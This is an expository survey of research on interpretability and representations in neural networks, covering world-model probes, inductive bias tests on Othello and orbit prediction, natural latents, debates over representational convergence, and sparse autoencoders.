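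The trained model also did better than the random network on the stricter tests, but it was far from a linear world model. Its reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the random network. In AquaWorld it reached 35% of its ceiling, compared with 5% for the random network. The coordinates predicted 17% of the variation in the trained model's 32 leading directions and 2% in the random network's. On the other style, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network.

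In larger versions of DINOv3, the positions were easier to decode but accounted for a smaller share of the variance. From the smallest version to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. It is useful for a general-purpose model to represent much more than the positions of six figures, so the smaller share isn't necessarily a defect.

Reverse prediction also has weaknesses. It gives a low score to a property that a network encodes faithfully along a curve. On two standard sets of test images, random networks had a higher reverse R² than trained networks, although the properties were harder to read from the random ones. Nearly all of the random networks' variation lay in a few directions, which makes a high score easier to reach.

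### What a model assumes when it learns something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a trained model learns a new task from a few examples, whereas a probe tests the finished network. A few examples never determine the right answer for every other input, so the model has to extrapolate. Its tendency to extrapolate in certain ways is its *inductive bias*. If the model has learned the structure of its domain, its extrapolations should follow that structure.

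One of their domains is a walker on a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The model receives sequences of "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1, so they lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences, and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with many random labellings. If φ(x) is the state that sequence x leads to and m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer, they measure two things:

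- respecting states: P[m(x) = m(x′)] when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- distinguishing states: 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′)] when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both measures are necessary, because a model that always answers 0 respects every state but distinguishes none. The scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

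Before this test, every model's most likely next move had been legal 100% of the time. That is a weak check because "stay" is legal everywhere, so a model could pass by always choosing it.

In Othello, training on 20 million games gave the transformer no advantage in the inductive bias test. It scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them, while the same design without previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Across the designs tested, models with better scores also did better at new tasks that depend on the board, such as deciding which player has more discs.

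Vafa and colleagues found that the models instead tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed the right set of moves. Training had rewarded the models for predicting legal moves, which required only part of the board.

### The orbit experiment

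Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the orbits by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each planet. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The paper then fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

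Next they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out which law its predictions followed. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. Three of them were

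F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)).

None of these contains the distance. Each is also the cosine of a number between −1 and 1, so the force cannot vary by more than a factor of about 1.9. Under Newton's law, halving the distance alone makes the force four times as strong.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a separate rule for each sample. The formulas themselves deserve less weight, because symbolic regression always returns some formula and, if the predictions are poor, may fit their errors differently each time. But the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the fault lies in the transformer's predictions.

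### Does Newton's force appear under other conditions?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed how the model is trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than any other two tokens, so the model has to learn which bins are close. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, since a linear readout recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an R² of 0.86. A model needs accurate distances to compute a force that depends on them.

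They gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The model given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately.

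Much of the result for two positions follows from the arithmetic of motion. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

A network that receives only the two latest positions has to compute the acceleration in some form to predict well, and acceleration is proportional to force. The simulation also used the same central mass for every orbit, so the network never had to infer a mass, which the original experiment required. Liu and colleagues showed that the training set-up determines which description of the orbits a network computes, but they used only linear probes, so it remains unknown whether their model would use the force in a new task.

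Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, question the use of fine-tuning as a test. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the transformer's activations, leaving the transformer unchanged. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the activations that tracked speed and distance. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and they argue that such uniform data let the network discard information it needed for other cases.

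Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. The original networks predicted badly on simulated supernovae, and probes on those networks reached a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the true energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching a network the task.

Internò and Klindt worked on both this paper and the October paper on how little a linear probe can prove. By that standard, 0.91 shows that the force is easy to read from the activations, but not that the network organises orbits by force or uses it to predict them. Vafa and colleagues could also accept both correlations, because they ask what a model brings to a new task, and information that disappears during the first round of new training doesn't help with that. The orbit experiment can't show whether that information would survive training on more varied data.

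### Keeping up with a changing world

A model can represent every state correctly and still be wrong about what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, test for this in systems that control simulated machines by predicting how their own activations will change. If hₜ is the system's state at time t, aₜ the action it takes and p its learned prediction rule, they require

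p(hₜ, aₜ) = hₜ₊₁.

Predicting the model's next internal state must give the same result as letting the machine move and then encoding its new state. Different states of the machine must also correspond to different internal states of the model.

Probes can miss errors in a model's prediction rule. One experiment used a perfect copy of a simulator's state and added noise only to the prediction rule. Probes still read the state with an R² of 1, but control of the machine got worse.

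They then tested three leading systems on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. None met the standard. One of them, TD-MPC2, controlled the pendulum and the cart well after learning from images, even though its predictions for both bore almost no relation to what happened. It also contained components that had learned directly which actions earn rewards, and control was much worse when planning used the prediction rule alone. A system can therefore succeed at a task because of a part that has little to do with its model of the world.

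### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

If part of a network's activations represents a disc on a square, changing that part should have the same effect as changing the disc. Othello is a good test because its rules determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. Random damage to the activations would probably lead to more illegal moves, and would hardly ever produce the right moves for a different board.

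*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues edited the board they had decoded from Othello-GPT's activations, after which the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by moving the activations along the linear directions for "mine" and "yours". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites research suggesting that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

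The edits show that Othello-GPT uses the board for the task it was trained on. This is compatible with the poor Othello scores in the inductive bias test, which show that similar models don't rely on the board when they learn a different task. A network can have a circuit that computes legal moves from a board without any general tendency to connect new labels with boards.

Edits also work for less tidy domains. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studied how Llama 2 represents the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. The dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. By adding vectors that follow this curve to the model's activations, Modell could shift the release year the model gave towards a chosen target.

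### Which claims need which evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one level can't establish a claim at a higher one. Applied to Othello, the levels look like this:

| Evidence | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do the activations vary with the owner of the disc on d4? | The owner can be read from the activations |
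| Intervention | Does editing those activations change the predicted moves across many games? | The activations influence the moves in the games tested |
| Counterfactual | In this game, would the model have rejected c4 if it had represented the disc on d4 as the opponent's? | An explanation of this particular prediction |

The paper's example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations h predict the refusal y, then P(y | h) differs from P(y), but this observation doesn't show that h causes the refusal. An earlier layer might detect violent words, change h as a side effect and trigger the refusal by another route. To rule this out, researchers set the activations to a chosen value h′ and measure P(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" means that they impose the value rather than observe it. If refusals become more common, they have found a way to control the model under the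 conditions they tested, but it may not work against new kinds of attack.

A counterfactual claim is about one case, such as a harmful request that the model answered. Researchers can run a network again on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. This shows what that particular edit would have done, but researchers can't tell what would have happened if the model had "recognised the request as harmful" unless they know which edit changes that and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without further assumptions or controlled data of this kind.

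Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, for example by saying that a component "encodes" a concept after only a probing experiment. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely by convention.

If transplanting some activations changes a model's answer, those activations are sufficient to change it, but they may not be necessary, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both ways, by inserting the activations where they were missing and disrupting them where they were present. The edits to Othello-GPT show that changing the board directions is enough to change the predicted moves. To show that those directions are also necessary, researchers would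 have to remove them and check that the model can no longer predict legal moves.

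## Whether different learners arrive at the same representation

Two networks can predict the same data equally well and still divide the domain into different categories. An accurate network therefore may not have learned categories that a biologist would recognise, or even that another network would learn from the same photographs. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the same problem for scientific theories, which can make all the same testable predictions and still have very different internal structures.

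### Two descriptions of the same birds

Imagine a species whose birds differ in size, z₁, and in darkness, z₂. The two traits are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so their probability density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

The density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the average bird, so turning the axes leaves it unchanged. Turning them by 45 degrees gives

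u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Large dark birds have a high u₁, and small dark birds have a high u₂. Both variables have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for variables of this kind means they are independent.

Suppose one model draws z₁ and z₂ at random and turns them into a photograph. A rival model can draw u₁ and u₂, convert them back into z₁ and z₂, and then produce the photograph as the first model does. Each photograph has the same probability under both models, so no collection of photographs can show whether the birds vary in size and darkness or in the two mixtures. Latent variables are *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, up to stated changes such as reordering, so size and darkness are not identifiable here.

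A rotation would not work for every distribution. If each trait were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the birds would fill a square, and its corners would reveal the original axes. But in 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that nonlinear transformations can thoroughly mix any two or more independent latent variables that have a probability density, while leaving the distribution of the data unchanged. The proof showed that finding separate factors such as size and colour in unlabelled data, which many researchers had hoped networks would do and called disentanglement, requires further assumptions about the data or the model.

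A trained network has a similar freedom wherever a linear readout follows its activations. If W is the readout's matrix and V is any invertible matrix, the activations Vh with the readout WV⁻¹ give the same outputs as h with W. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied which of these versions training produces, using a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on the distances between inputs or on which inputs were nearest neighbours, however many examples they were trained on. With weight decay, which penalises large parameters, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. Weight decay had a weaker effect in ordinary image networks, where all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours even without it.

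### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure, regardless of how Bob's learning works, that her latent variable is a function of his, so that anyone who knows the value of his also knows the value of hers.

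Their answer uses two conditions. *Mediation* means that the latent variable Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that they are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that each observation alone determines the latent variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas in a closed container, the temperature of the gas comes very close to meeting both conditions. We can measure the temperature in either region. Once we know it, we can learn practically nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

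Suppose that Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Independent variables can always be equal only if they have a single possible value. For example, if Alice's latent could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) would differ half the time. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

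Alice also needs redundancy if she wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially accounts for whatever X₁ and X₂ share, or X₂, which does the same. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone.

If both agents have natural latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's. The two latents can still differ by the rotation. If every part of a photograph revealed a bird's size and darkness, and the parts had nothing else in common, then (z₁, z₂) and (u₁, u₂) would both be natural latents. Alice could translate Bob's description into hers, but they would sort birds by different traits.

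### The biased coin

The theorem also holds approximately. Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the chance of heads, so that chance satisfies mediation exactly.

The majority side nearly satisfies redundancy because both batches usually have the same majority. The majorities are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair, which for 1,000 flips means that its probability of heads is within about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03 of one half. About 6% of the possible coins are in that range. For those coins, one batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the other's majority, which comes to about 0.06 bits when averaged over all coins. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058 bits.

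The theorem implies that someone who knows the chance of heads has little uncertainty about the majority side. That uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits, and a more careful version of the proof halves this bound. An agent whose model contains the chance of heads can therefore nearly always work out the majority side. An agent that knows only the majority side can't work out the chance of heads, because "mostly heads" could describe a coin with a 60% chance of heads or one with a 90% chance. The majority side is redundant but doesn't mediate, so it isn't a natural latent. The chance of heads is approximately a natural latent, since either batch gives a good estimate of it.

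With only two flips, neither flip reveals much about the coin, and an earlier post also called *Natural Latents* gives this as an example with no good natural latent. The exact number of heads across both batches wouldn't work as a natural latent either. Anyone who knows that total can subtract the heads in one batch to get the heads in the other, so the batches are not independent given the total.

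### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob must divide the data into the same two parts, and each of their latents must account for everything the parts share. Many properties people care about also fail the redundancy condition. For example, if a bird's sex shows only in its crown, the rest of the picture doesn't determine it, and a model can predict the picture well without having a variable for sex that others could translate.

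The most criticized assumption is that both agents make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, gives a counterexample for agents who agree only approximately. X₁ and X₂ are each a string of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, while Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The whole million-bit string is a natural latent for Alice, but an empty latent is enough for Bob because he expects X₁ and X₂ to share almost no information. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, but their latents differ by a million bits.

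Some readers of the post replied that this is how learning ought to work, since one decisive experiment can change how scientists think about the brain. Others doubted that agents with slightly different training data would differ in this way. Fifty bits is also a large gap, because each agent considers the other's world about a quadrillion times less likely than its own. Still, real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and the counterexample rules out the simplest way of extending the theorem to them. As a fix, the post suggests building the latent by redrawing each part of the data from its probability given the other parts. The authors proved a bound for such latents, but it gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

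### How researchers measure agreement

Real networks might converge without any such guarantee. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that image and language models converge as they grow. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the 2024 paper's theoretical argument assumes that every sensor maps events to observations one to one, so that two events would occur together equally often in pictures and in text. A camera that blocks ultraviolet light violates this assumption.

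An image model may describe an input with 768 numbers and a language model with 4,096, so researchers can't compare the numbers directly. Finding a linear map from one set of activations to the other shows little if there are no more inputs than dimensions, because such a map then nearly always exists, even between unrelated networks. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations to ignore.

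The usual solution is to compare relations among inputs. Researchers run the image model on *n* pictures and the language model on their captions. They then compute each model's *kernel*, a table with an entry Kᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ for the similarity of inputs *i* and *j*. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) removes the average of each row and column and compares the resulting tables K̄ᴬ and K̄ᴮ:

CKA = Σ K̄ᴬᵢⱼK̄ᴮᵢⱼ / √(Σ(K̄ᴬᵢⱼ)² · Σ(K̄ᴮᵢⱼ)²).

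The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. It is a global measure because it uses all pairs of inputs, however far apart.

*Neighbour overlap* uses only the *k* nearest neighbours of each input. Suppose *k* = 3 and a picture of a blue tit has a great tit, a coal tit and a blue mug as its neighbours, while its caption is closest to the captions of the great tit, the coal tit and a robin. Two of the three neighbours match, so the overlap is 2/3. The score is the average overlap over all *n* inputs. For unrelated models, the expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1).

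If one model places three animals at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the blue tit, and another places them at 1, 2 and 30, the blue tit's neighbours match perfectly, but CKA is sensitive to the difference. Rotating a network's activations changes neither the neighbour comparison nor CKA, because rotation preserves every product hᵢ · hⱼ. So even a perfect score on either measure would not show whether both networks have separate directions for size and darkness.

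Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and set k = 10. The overlap between language models and image models rose as the language models became more capable, but the scores are low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured 0.135 for the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. This is nearly 14 times the chance level, but it means a picture and its caption share on average only 1.35 of their ten neighbours.

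### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can also get higher similarity scores without having more in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. The expected CKA between unrelated activations grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so wide networks score higher by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more chances of a high score, because two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons while two 40-layer networks allow 1,600.

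To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the highest score. After many shuffles, they took the level *c* that only about 5% of the scores exceeded, and computed

calibrated score = (raw score − c) / (1 − c),

with zero for anything below *c*. A raw score of 0.5 with c = 0.4 becomes 0.17.

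Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a further test, they found no agreement on the distances between neighbours. They therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They call it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Networks that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not follow.

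### Neighbours in a larger crowd

Koepke and colleagues questioned even the agreement on nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles only because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, an image model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make, so the two neighbours don't match even though both are reasonable.

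With 15 million pictures and *k* still at 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so a large collection doesn't eliminate all agreement. When Koepke and colleagues raised *k* to 1% of the collection, the overlap between image and language models was stable. The models agree on broad groups such as vehicles but not on the finer order within those groups.

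Short captions could be the reason, since they leave out details such as pose, so Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write longer ones. Agreement improved but levelled off with captions of 100 to 250 words. They then compared how the models rank all the distances between pictures. Agreement between image and language models was only 51% to 58% of that between image models. On CKA, which gives more weight to the broadest differences, it was 83% to 92%.

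### The replies of September and October 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore used a global measure that ignores distances, the number of links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. This overlap remained after calibration for all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size.

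You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to 0.39, and the scores fell to 39% of their original values for neighbours and 35% for trees. Any such penalty lowers the scores, so this drop alone proves little. More importantly, the stricter the penalty, the less the scores grew with model size, for both neighbours and trees. The researchers concluded that networks converge on local and global relations, but much less on distances.

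In October, Shi and colleagues replied that the tree is a less global measure than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing one of the input's longer links with that one would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

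Their reply to Gröger and colleagues concerns how calibration handles the search for the highest-scoring layers. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and *c* depends on the layers where the chance level is highest, which need not be the layers that match best. Suppose the best layer scores 0.40 in a small model and 0.50 in a large one, and both layers have a chance level of 0.10. If another layer raises *c* to 0.15 in the small model and 0.40 in the large one, the calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.17, and the large model appears to match less well. With the best layers' own chance level, the scores would be 0.33 and 0.44.

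Shi and colleagues checked this on four families of language models. The table shows how closely the highest CKA score followed model size. A value of 1 means the score always rose as model size increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

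The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in model families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues used only the middle layer or only the last layer, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

This is a good reason to doubt that calibration disproved global convergence, but weak evidence for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. When Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score, the LLaMA-1 trend still reversed, contrary to their prediction. The results also depend on whether researchers cap extreme activation values before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues do.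 Without the cap, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, whose growth calibration had left intact.

### A ladder of criteria

Shi and colleagues explain the dispute with their *Lattice Representation Hypothesis*. They call one test of agreement stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Agreement on all distances is the strongest test in this ordering, and agreement on neighbours is one of the weakest. Huh and colleagues claimed that models converge on distances, but they measured agreement on neighbours. Neighbour overlap with a fixed *k* also becomes a finer test as the collection grows, which accounts for at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. Koepke and colleagues describe the drop in much the same way.

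The hypothesis claims that the training procedure and the objective determine which tests independently trained models pass. This is a stronger claim than that different tests give different answers, which is hard to dispute. Besides the experiment with weight decay, Shi and colleagues analysed two objectives that train a network to recognise which inputs belong together. In a simplified model with unlimited data, one learner recovers the true squared distances D, and the other learns 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. With t = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 0.79 and 1.73. The order is the same, so each input has the same nearest neighbours in both representations, although the distances differ.

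This explanation of the Aristotelian pattern doesn't fit the pretrained models. Shi and colleagues tried to convert each image model's distances into the language model's, first with a straight-line formula and then with any curve that preserves order. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference than the straight line did. Image and language models differ in which things they represent as more alike, and a change of scale can't remove that difference.

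### What remains open

None of these papers disputes that image and language models agree on broad groups more than chance would predict, but it is less clear whether the agreement will keep growing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that agreement with DINOv2 levelled off among models that do better on reasoning and knowledge tests. The earlier rise in agreement partly continued on two measures of how well models predict and complete ordinary text. The researchers kept the image models fixed, so better image models might still raise the agreement.

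It is also unclear whether the shared groups come from the world or from the people who took the pictures and wrote the captions. As Landau and Keren argue, agreement alone doesn't settle what the models' states stand for.

The scores don't change when a representation is rotated, so researchers also can't use them to tell whether two networks contain the same individual features. They have to extract the features and compare them one by one, but sparse autoencoders can produce different features from one run to the next, even when trained on the same network.

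## How categories are extracted from a trained model

Statisticians had methods for finding hidden factors and groups in data long before anyone extracted features from neural networks. These methods return factors or groups for almost any data, and people are tempted to treat the results as real things, a mistake called reification.

Factor analysis explains the correlations among several measurements by a smaller number of unobserved factors. Imagine a species in which three independent genetic influences, a, b and c, each with variance 1, affect the birds' measurements like this:

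wing = a + b, beak = b + c, leg = a + c.

Each measurement has variance 2, and each pair of measurements shares one influence, so the correlation between any two is ½. A single factor reproduces these correlations exactly if its correlation with each measurement is √½ ≈ 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. A biologist would probably name the factor "body size", but the name isn't evidence of a common cause, and in this example nothing affects all three measurements.

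Clustering can also produce categories from data that have no natural groups. The method *k-means* divides data into a chosen number of groups so that the squared distances from the group averages are as small as possible. Suppose ten birds have beaks of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 19 millimetres. If a researcher asks for two groups, k-means puts the beaks of 10 to 14 millimetres in one and those of 15 to 19 in the other. The squared distances add up to 82.5 around the overall average but only 20 around the two group averages, so the groups explain 76% of the variance. Three groups would explain 89%. The researcher might write about short-billed and long-billed birds, although a 14-millimetre beak is much closer in length to a 15-millimetre beak than to a 10-millimetre one.

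### From activations to a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do something similar to a network's activations, with tens of thousands of categories. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained a number of them on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ran the model on 500 million tokens of web text and collected the activations *h* at one layer, 2,304 numbers per token. An encoder turns these into 73,728 numbers *z*, one for each entry in a dictionary:

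z = σ(Uh + b).

Here U is a matrix, b is a list of constants, and σ sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = Dz + c.

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one entry, and *z* determines how much of each direction to add. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to lower the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first part measures the error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active entries, and λ sets its weight.

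For example, suppose *h* has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ and 2d₃. Both versions reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so the loss is lower when only d₃ is used.

The penalty also makes active entries too weak. With only d₃ active, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. Several newer designs control sparsity differently. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. In the main comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, about 160 of the 73,728 entries were active per token.

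### Why sparsity might find real units

The hope that dictionary entries match a network's own features rests on an assumption about how the network stores them. Each feature is supposed to have a fixed direction, and the activations are supposed to be a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Almost all the strengths are zero for any given input, so features with overlapping directions are rarely active together. A network can therefore have more features than activations.

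If this is right, sparsity removes the freedom to rotate the axes, which made size and darkness unidentifiable in the earlier example. Suppose two features are active independently, each on 1% of inputs. Of the inputs with at least one active feature, 99.5% have exactly one, so nearly all of them lie along one of two lines. Axes turned by 45 degrees would need two active entries for each of these inputs, which raises the penalty.

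Some features don't fit the assumption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary needs many entries to cover such a shape, each for a small part of it. For Llama-3.1-8B's representation of years, most of the dictionaries tested had some entries for particular decades and others for particular final digits. An SAE still returns a dictionary when features don't fit the assumption, just as k-means returned two groups of beaks.

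### Searching for known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four designs with the ideal settings of 3,200 entries and about 20 active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine with some entry was above 0.8, an angle of less than 37 degrees.

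When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, also recovered almost none.

In a more realistic version, the features appeared anywhere from about once in 300,000 examples to once in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

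A dictionary can explain much of the variance while finding few of the features because a small share of the features accounts for most of the activity. With these frequencies, the most common 9% account for about 59%. Explained variance measures how well the dictionary summarises the data, as it did for the beaks, and a dictionary can summarise the data well without having the right categories.

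The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of real networks. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. But TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, so the design that ranks best on artificial data may not be the best one to use on a language model.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On Gemma-2-2B, the same researchers tested how well a dictionary can score if training hardly changes its directions. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder's directions instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The last column of the table combines results from different versions.

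| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

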